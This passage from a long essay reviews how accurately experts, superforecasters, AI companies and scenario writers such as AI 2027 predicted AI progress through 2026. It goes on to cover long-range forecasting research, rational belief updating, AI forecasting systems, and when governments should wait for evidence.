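These forecasts don't include the experts' probabilities for an early solution. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would mean about 6% a year and about 7% for the period up to September 2026. An 81% chance by the end of 2040 would mean about 12% for the same period. Most of the experts probably expected AI to be more capable in the 2030s than in 2026, so their actual probabilities for that period would have been lower.

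Close followers of AI were also surprised. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". Both he and the panel had expected AI to take longer to master FrontierMath. Fewer than a quarter of the panel's experts thought it would do so by the end of 2030. Todd had also expected a large gap between finding answers that mathematicians already know, as FrontierMath requires, and having new insights. This view was plausible, and many people who doubt short timelines believe something similar about other fields.

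Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the advances in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for being right, but many prominent people made bold claims about AI that year, and we can't tell from one correct forecast whether he had better evidence or was lucky.

The signs were much clearer by January 2026, but still not enough to forecast the year's progress reliably. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, published ten forecasts for the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. It gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, which several systems did. It gave about a 20% chance that AI would write from scratch a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical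 computer science. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. The blog counts this second forecast as only "beaten in spirit", because some readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper.

Part of the problem was that Todd had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who expects two more points each year will predict 12% four years later. If the score keeps doubling every year instead, it will reach 64%.

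This arithmetic doesn't explain why AI moved so quickly from benchmark questions to famous open problems. But computers can check proofs, unlike most work, so an AI system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. The error of nearly three decades is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the same researchers will be about surgery or management. But it is strong evidence against any forecast that depends on AI being unable to produce new ideas.

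### Revenue, use and the economy

Forecasters also underestimated how much people would pay for AI. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of the ranges that respondents were 80% sure of contained the answer, the worst result on any question.

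Forecasts were too low again the next year. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue has also grown too fast for assessments of past forecasts to stay current. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which used figures from the spring, put AI revenue well behind the path to about $100 billion a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched in 2024. A few months later the two companies together had reached that figure, though whether this makes him right depends on whether he meant one company or several.

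People also used AI at work slightly more than forecasters had expected. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

However, forecasters overestimated public concern. The AI Digest's median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did. A few respondents had forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses to make the issue matter more to people.

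The record on dangerous abilities was mixed. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Respondents seem to have been right to doubt that AI would invent new kinds of weapon, but they missed that it could give useful help to people with only basic training, which was enough for the higher weapons rating.

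Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This is consistent with the error about revenue. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, and $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of that, so AI companies can earn twice what anyone expected with little effect on national statistics.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except on revenue. That is a large exception, because businesses seldom multiply their spending on something that isn't useful to them. They could be paying in the hope of later benefits, but this becomes less plausible with each year of revenue growth.

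### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

Most forecasts in a survey are separate numbers, but *AI 2027* told a continuous story with dates, so its writers could estimate how far events have progressed through it. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule. At 65%, a development the scenario placed ten months ahead takes about fifteen months.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, judging only by its numerical predictions. They also thought that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, for example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 but few people used them, while specialised coding agents quietly began to change programmers' work.

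The 65% depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them by subject and then averaged the groups, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. To their credit, they preferred the lower figure, even though the higher ones would have made their forecasts look better.

The parts of the scenario also moved at very different speeds:

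- *Coding benchmarks* ran far behind. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it rose only to 74.5%.
- *Revenue* ran slightly ahead in 2025, when OpenAI reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. It then ran far ahead. The scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
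- *Company valuations* ran behind. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- *Time horizons* were at 104% of the pace or at 66%, depending on which curve one uses. The graph published with the scenario contained an error that made its forecast look faster than the forecasters' model implied.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70 and 90% of the pace in their story. At 75%, the world would have covered about twelve months of the story in the sixteen months since publication. Some of the increase reflects faster progress, and a preliminary analysis in July had already given 75%. But they also stopped grading older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and the one for SWE-bench Verified had been among the worst misses. Leaving out old predictions makes sense for measuring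 the present pace, but it makes the new estimate hard to compare with the earlier one. A score that includes the failed predictions is better for judging the forecasters.

Politics was harder to foresee than technology. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. Lifland and colleagues doubt this happened, because they say they would probably have heard about it. The scenario also predicted that China's best models would be six months behind the American leader, which was about right, since one analysis puts the gap at about seven months. The biggest error among the scenario's numerical predictions was about how much the public would care about AI, and the AI Digest's respondents made the same mistake.

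The pace is an average of measures that can change abruptly. In August, the speed-up of research from AI was well behind schedule, but by November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead. Much of that change comes from better information about a quantity that outsiders can barely observe, so it doesn't mean that eight or nine months of progress happened in three months.

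*AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than most forecasts that seemed sober when it appeared. Its writers' median forecasts were also later than the dates it gave. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, while the group's model at the time gave December 2028. He had added time for factors the model left out, and in August he thought the later date looked more accurate.

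### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By the end of that period, according to *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that went into finished products. The essay's explanation for the error is that programmers everywhere could not have adopted the models in half a year, even if the models had been good enough.

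AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September, and it counts this forecast among the four that were wrong. Two of the others came from company leaders. Elon Musk had suggested that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance in 2022.

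One success in five is a poor record, but the Ledger collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the rashest. Some verdicts also depend on treating a remark as a firm forecast. Musk wrote only that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human by then, and whether AI agents joined the workforce in 2025 is debatable. Such loose statements let speakers get attention for a bold date and later point to the hedge.

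Todd judges the leaders much less harshly. He finds that they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that when they said something would happen in six months, someone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well". Several of the things they promised did arrive, though late. But this rule allows up to three times as long as the leaders predicted. Applied in proportion to longer forecasts, it would count a January 2025 forecast that something would happen by the end of 2027 as roughly right if it happened by the end of 2033.

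Amodei's and Altman's most important claims are also still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Their nearly correct forecasts about coding tools and mathematics lend those claims some support. That support would be stronger if their misses had been about test results rather than about AI taking over work in ordinary firms, which the larger claims also seem to require.

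### Reading the panel's long-range forecasts

The Institute's panel has also made long-range forecasts. These are easy to misquote, and the Institute itself misquoted one in November 2025, when it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finds new cures for cancer. The experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality.

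A reader objected online that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, raised this with the Institute and published a full explanation. An expert who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Yet the first expert gives the scenario no chance of winning a majority. The closest of the three scenarios may also be a bad match for what happens, so a vote for the rapid one would not mean that AI had cured cancer. The Institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

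The panel's 2026 forecast of AGI needs the same care, because its median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so the overall probability of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A straight line between the panel's conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%) puts that point in 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also thought AGI before 2100 was 80% likely, and their conditional median was 2047.

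Recent surprises have changed the panel's forecasts a little. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Reassuringly, the larger change came from the superforecasters, whose AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament had been less accurate than the experts'. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

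### Which questions produced the verdict

Todd's comparison covers 18 months and most of these groups. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only the company leaders tended to be too optimistic. The tournament and the panel support ranking experts above superforecasters for forecasts of test scores. But his choice of questions could exaggerate how much forecasters as a whole underestimated progress.

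Several of Todd's comparisons involve dates that had not arrived when he wrote in October 2026. If AI has already scored 40%, a forecast of 32% by the end of the year has been shown to be too low, but a forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Anyone who grades forecasts early will therefore find the ones that were too low and miss many that were too high. For example, Todd expected the leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but says this may prove too optimistic.

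His questions also lean towards mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest. Planned Obsolescence's ten forecasts for 2026 covered a wider range of tasks. By August, AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. Nobody had documented an AI system planning a child's birthday party for twenty guests from start to finish, and AI clearly could not yet plan a wedding for a hundred. Overall, according to the blog, AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted. The blog adds that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

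A different choice of questions can produce the opposite error. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own twelve-month forecasts since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Only two of its ten forecasts from 2025 were full hits. It finds that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. For instance, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that didn't happen until later.

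These forecasters seem to have expected progress too soon, while Todd's seem to have expected it too late, and much of the difference comes from the format. The State of AI Report lists events predicted to happen within a year. If one happens late, the forecast counts as a miss, but events missing from the list, such as a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, don't count against the report. Numerical questions with fixed dates, like the panel's, can show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little, provided that graders wait for the date. Many of the panel's forecasts are due at the end of December 2026, and the next group from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030.

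## Whether accuracy about the next year says anything about the next decades

The AI forecasts that have resolved were made only one to three years in advance, while people with short and long timelines disagree about the next several decades. The accuracy of those forecasts can help settle the disagreement only if skill at forecasting one year ahead carries over to forecasting twenty.

Forecasts of AGI itself can't show whether people who are accurate about the next year are also accurate about the next decades. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in any given year and another gives it 6%. The chance of it arriving within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly chance, so over 25 years the first person gives AGI a 22% chance and the second gives it 79%. If next year passes without AGI, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0036, both close to the perfect score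 of 0. A year without AGI is only 1.05 times as likely on the first view as on the second, and five such years in a row are 1.3 times as likely.

People also tend to underestimate how quickly a yearly risk adds up, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war compounds to 63% over a century, but someone who averages the years will still say 1%.

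### Accuracy and long-run beliefs in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested the link in another way, by asking its 169 participants to forecast both short-run events, such as benchmark scores, and the risk of global catastrophe by 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed tournaments of this kind as a possible way to advance debates about the long run, which tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

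The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more worried or less worried than the others.

With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15 either way, so a strong link between scores and beliefs would probably have shown up. A weaker link between skill and beliefs could easily have gone undetected, because a score on 38 questions also reflects luck. If lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as a correlation of only 0.15 between scores and beliefs.

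The comparison was between short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100. Nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right, so short-run skill could still turn out to help with long-run questions. But the best short-run forecasters disagreed about long-run risk about as much as everyone else, so their record gives no reason to prefer either side. If they had all expected low risk, that would have been some reason to expect it. The long-run questions were about catastrophes, so the result applies to AGI dates only by analogy.

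Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and extrapolating the current trend. The Institute thinks this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. If 5% of the events happen, someone who gives every event a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.05, which is better than the 0.07 for someone who gives each a 20% chance. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

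Predicting no change works well in quiet periods but always misses a major break. It would have been wrong on all four of the tournament's settled questions about AI test scores and the Mathematical Olympiad, so its good average accuracy is a weak reason to expect AI to leave the world much as it is. Extending a trend is more promising, but the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. Extending METR's time horizons suggests that AI will complete month-long tasks before 2030, while extending the long-run trend in US output suggests growth of about 2% a year for decades.

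Forecasters can instead look for short-run questions whose answers would change their long-run views. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

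Even the answer to a well-chosen question would leave such groups far apart. Suppose both groups see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned group should move from 20% to 43%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.36%. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

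### Do benchmark errors mean that AGI will come sooner?

Experts underestimated AI's benchmark scores, which may mean that their forecast dates for AGI are too late as well. The strength of this evidence depends first on how many separate mistakes they made.

If the tournament's four AI questions had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied only a 0.2% chance of all four results, which would be very hard to blame on bad luck. But if the pace of language models decided all four, the chance could have been as high as 9% (the lowest of the experts' four probabilities), which is unlikely but not astonishing.

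*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI solved one in September. Some of the experts Alexander describes don't accept that anything is wrong with the forecasts, but several years of errors in the same direction are good evidence that forecasts of test scores and mathematics are biased, not just unlucky.

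When AI masters a benchmark sooner than a forecaster expected, the revised date for AGI depends on whether later progress will also be faster than expected. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expected AI to master a benchmark in 2030 and then take 15 more years to be able to do most jobs, reaching AGI in 2045, but AI masters the benchmark in 2026. If the second stage still takes 15 years, AGI arrives in 2041. If progress is twice as fast as forecast in both stages, the second takes seven and a half years and AGI arrives in 2033 or 2034.

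The benchmark result doesn't show which of these dates is better, because it isn't evidence about the second stage. Evidence from outside the tests is mixed. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, but most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment. Anyone who moves the date all the way to 2033 is assuming that whatever made test scores rise quickly will also speed up work that is harder to measure. That may be true, but they would need to argue for it separately.

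Readers can also correct for the same error twice. The experts who gave 2050 as their median date for AGI in spring 2026 had already seen the previous three years of benchmark results. A reader who takes ten years off that date because experts' 2022 forecasts were too slow may be repeating an adjustment the experts have already made. A reader also corrects twice by moving the experts' date earlier because of the benchmarks and then averaging it with a forecast from Lifland's group, which relies on much of the same evidence.

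To avoid this, a reader should look for errors that experts made *after* they had adjusted. For example, in April 2026 the panel's experts still expected METR's time horizon to grow more slowly than it did. Such errors justify raising the experts' forecasts of next year's scores. They also justify giving more probability to early AGI dates than the experts do, but nobody can calculate from these errors how much more.

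### What researchers know about long-range forecasts

Some people draw the opposite lesson and ignore every date more than a few years away because they think long-range forecasting doesn't work. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 search for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, which turned up surprisingly little evidence on whether it does.

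Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise, but the data needed to check them had disappeared or came from sources that disagreed. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, and few studies compared their forecasts with those of a simple rule, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their forecasts.

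Muehlhauser commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which gave odd verdicts in many cases.

Muehlhauser also examined Tetlock's well-known statement that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. The decline in Tetlock's data was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed from the claim, and nearly all the forecasts in it were for five years ahead or less. In Tetlock's later tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at picking the more likely outcome a year in advance. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. If their accuracy kept declining that slowly, they might still have some skill several years ahead, but the tournament didn't test this.

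In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published direct evidence from forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated the chance that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions would secede.

| | Specialists' Brier score | Other participants' Brier score | Increase in error per year of horizon |
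|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists were better than non-specialists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not border changes. On both subjects they beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. Forecasting 25 years ahead is therefore possible for at least some questions. Accuracy also fell more slowly for nuclear weapons, where specialists had an advantage, but with only two subjects this could be a coincidence.

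The study included only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The result also depends on how history happened to turn out. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

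Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose events that happen slowly and have known warning signs. In 1997 a specialist could see which countries had weapons programmes and how long earlier programmes had taken. AGI has no earlier cases to compare it with. The results therefore refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they give little support to any particular AGI date. They also don't justify ignoring dates, because people who ignore them usually plan as if nothing will change, which is itself a long-range forecast with no better record on this question.

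### Do repeated revisions make forecasts worthless?

A rational forecaster's probabilities should change when evidence arrives, so frequent changes to AGI dates don't by themselves make the dates worthless, though critics sometimes say they do. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change. For example, a forecaster who is certain they will say 30% next year should say 30% now.

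The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed a possible violation of this rule in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and many people who had not been worried about AI became much more worried. That makes sense if GPT-4 was better than they had expected. But someone who already expects models to keep improving, and expects to be alarmed when they do, should be alarmed now.

The rule limits how much beliefs should move overall. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

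Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads:

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start (0.25 × 0.75). Large changes of mind are therefore normal when the news is important. We would need to see a great deal of movement in one person's record to conclude that they are irrational. For someone who starts at 50%, the total has to exceed about 2.7, equivalent to moving from 50% to 80% and back fifteen times.

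When Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters change their minds somewhat too much, but hardly enough to make their forecasts useless.

A long run of changes to a forecast in the same direction can also be rational, as *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30%. Each month they have a 90% chance of seeing mildly encouraging evidence, which raises their probability by 2 points, and a 10% chance of seeing very discouraging evidence, which lowers it by 18. The expected change is zero, but about a third of such forecasters will go ten months without bad news, and their probability will climb steadily to 50%.

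Dates are harder to judge than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that changes in an expected value, such as an expected date, can never show irrationality on their own, because an outsider doesn't know how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster was considering. A date can also move when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year will always have a median date about 23 years away, so each year without AGI moves that date one year later. A forecaster who always answers "about 20 years" may therefore be reasoning well, though many who answer this way probably aren't.

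By this standard, the repeated shortening of timelines needs an explanation, because dates should tend to drift later as years pass without AGI. New information can justify some of the shortening. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an influential model that estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to build AGI. New calculations moved its median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, a review with newer data found that the original forecasters had underestimated how fast developers' effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, would grow, which is a reason to expect AGI even earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later and then earlier, so their revisions don't look like predictable drift.

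Broader groups of experts may have been slow to react. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If ChatGPT should have moved an expert from 20% to 50%, and the expert first moved only to 35%, the expert would keep revising upward even without further news. A reader who noticed this would have reason to go straight to 50%.

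However, a reader can't find the right date just by extending past revisions. Between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' forecast for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If the forecast had moved 13 years earlier again in each annual survey, it would have been 2034 in the 2024 survey and 2021 in the 2025 survey, which had already passed. To predict the next revision, the reader needs to identify evidence that the experts have underweighted.

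### Can AI systems forecast better?

If people have trouble with long-range forecasts, AI systems might do better. They have improved quickly at short-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

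The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as they age. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although they are known to do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but these are real limitations.

A further problem is that forecasters saw the market price for each market question ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, worked out in *The Copier Line* what score someone would get by copying that price. On ForecastBench's scale, 100 is perfect and saying 50% every time scores 50:

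| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entries. The superforecasters and Cassi AI came closest. The superforecasters also had the price, so access to it didn't make the comparison unfair to them, but it does mean that much of the measured accuracy came from the crowd. Crowds have also put prices on AGI dates, but nobody has yet been able to check those prices against an outcome.

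AI's most visible forecasting success came in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches.

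Rankings in the Cup also depend on how many questions people answer. In the spring contest, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by 1.25 a year later. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

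These results show that AI can match very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Much of its advantage there comes from doing more research than people have time for. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Nobody has published comparable records for the arrival of AGI, so a system can't find them by reading more. Developers can also improve a system within weeks if they learn quickly which of its forecasts were wrong, but they have to wait until 2045 to check a forecast for that year.

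AI systems have also done worse on less familiar kinds of question. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they were significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told him that AI is improving at these but is still behind the best people. The Institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same position. Forecasts about a slowdown in AI development are also forecasts of cause and effect, but researchers can't replay the real world.

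The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem suggests that AI systems share people's bias about AI progress, which is unsurprising if they use the same base rates and draw on the same experts.

Testing today's AI models on old long-range questions wouldn't spare us the wait for new forecasts to be resolved, because the models' training data already includes the answers. When the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions, it used only decisions since November 2024 and took care that the system couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. The system did no better than the market. A model trained only on text from before 2000 could be tested fairly on forecasts about 2025, but with so much less training text, it would probably be far weaker than the models whose forecasts people want to use.

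## When to wait for evidence, and what experts should say meanwhile

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check the long-range forecasts. They can act on the evidence they have or wait for more. Statisticians and economists worked out decades ago when waiting is the better choice. Their method requires an estimate of the chance that transformative AI will arrive very soon, but not a date for its arrival.

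### What waiting is worth

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a rational person's choice worse on average. Someone who looks at the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it. They gain on average if some possible result would change their choice, and otherwise they gain nothing. For example, a campaigner who would support the same law whether AGI came in 2028 or 2045 doesn't need a better forecast to decide whether to support it.

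Waiting a year for evidence has drawbacks, such as losing the benefits of acting sooner. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied such delays in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on developing wild land. Suppose a dam is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 6. A planner who had to decide today would build it, for an average gain of 2. If waiting a year would reveal the outcome, the planner could build only in the good case, for an average gain of 5, minus whatever the dam would have earned that year. Because the planner can't undo a dam, keeping the choice open is valuable even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

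Suppose that preparing for transformative AI would cost a government 10, that facing it unprepared would cost 100, and that the chance of transformation within five years is 30%. Never preparing would then cost 30 on average. If the government knew today whether transformation was coming in that period, it would prepare only when it needed to, at an average cost of 3. Knowing is therefore worth 7, the difference between that and the cost of preparing now.

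If the answer takes a year, transformation may come first. Let *f* be the chance that it comes in the first year. The government then pays 100 with probability *f*. With probability 0.30 − *f* it learns that transformation is still on the way and pays 10 to prepare. The average cost of waiting is:

100*f* + 10(0.30 − *f*) = 3 + 90*f*

| Chance of transformation in the first year | Average cost of waiting | Cost of preparing now |
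|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8 | 10 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 7.8% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 12 | 10 |
| 20% | 21 | 10 |

The five-year chance is 30% in every row, so two experts who agree on it can still give opposite advice if they disagree about the coming year. An expert who publishes only a median date, or who declines to give any number, leaves the government to guess the chance for the coming year. If the government guesses 5% and the expert would have said 10%, the government waits when it should have prepared.

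Real forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point. Toby Ord's wide distribution gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years and 10% within three, or roughly 3% in the first year. At the costs above, waiting would cost him about 5, half as much as preparing. The lowest figure in the November update by Lifland and colleagues is a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. Spread evenly, that is about 30% in the first year, and waiting would cost at least 30. (Beating experts is not the same as transforming the world, so this overstates the contrast somewhat.)

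The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year will settle the question. If the year's evidence points the right way only 80% of the time, and the chance of transformation in the first year is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 13.4, which is more than the loss from preparing at once. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the evidence were right at least about 92% of the time. Evidence about AI timelines is rarely that good. In the month METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil still differed by at least 30 percentage points on the probability that AI would surpass every expert before 2029.

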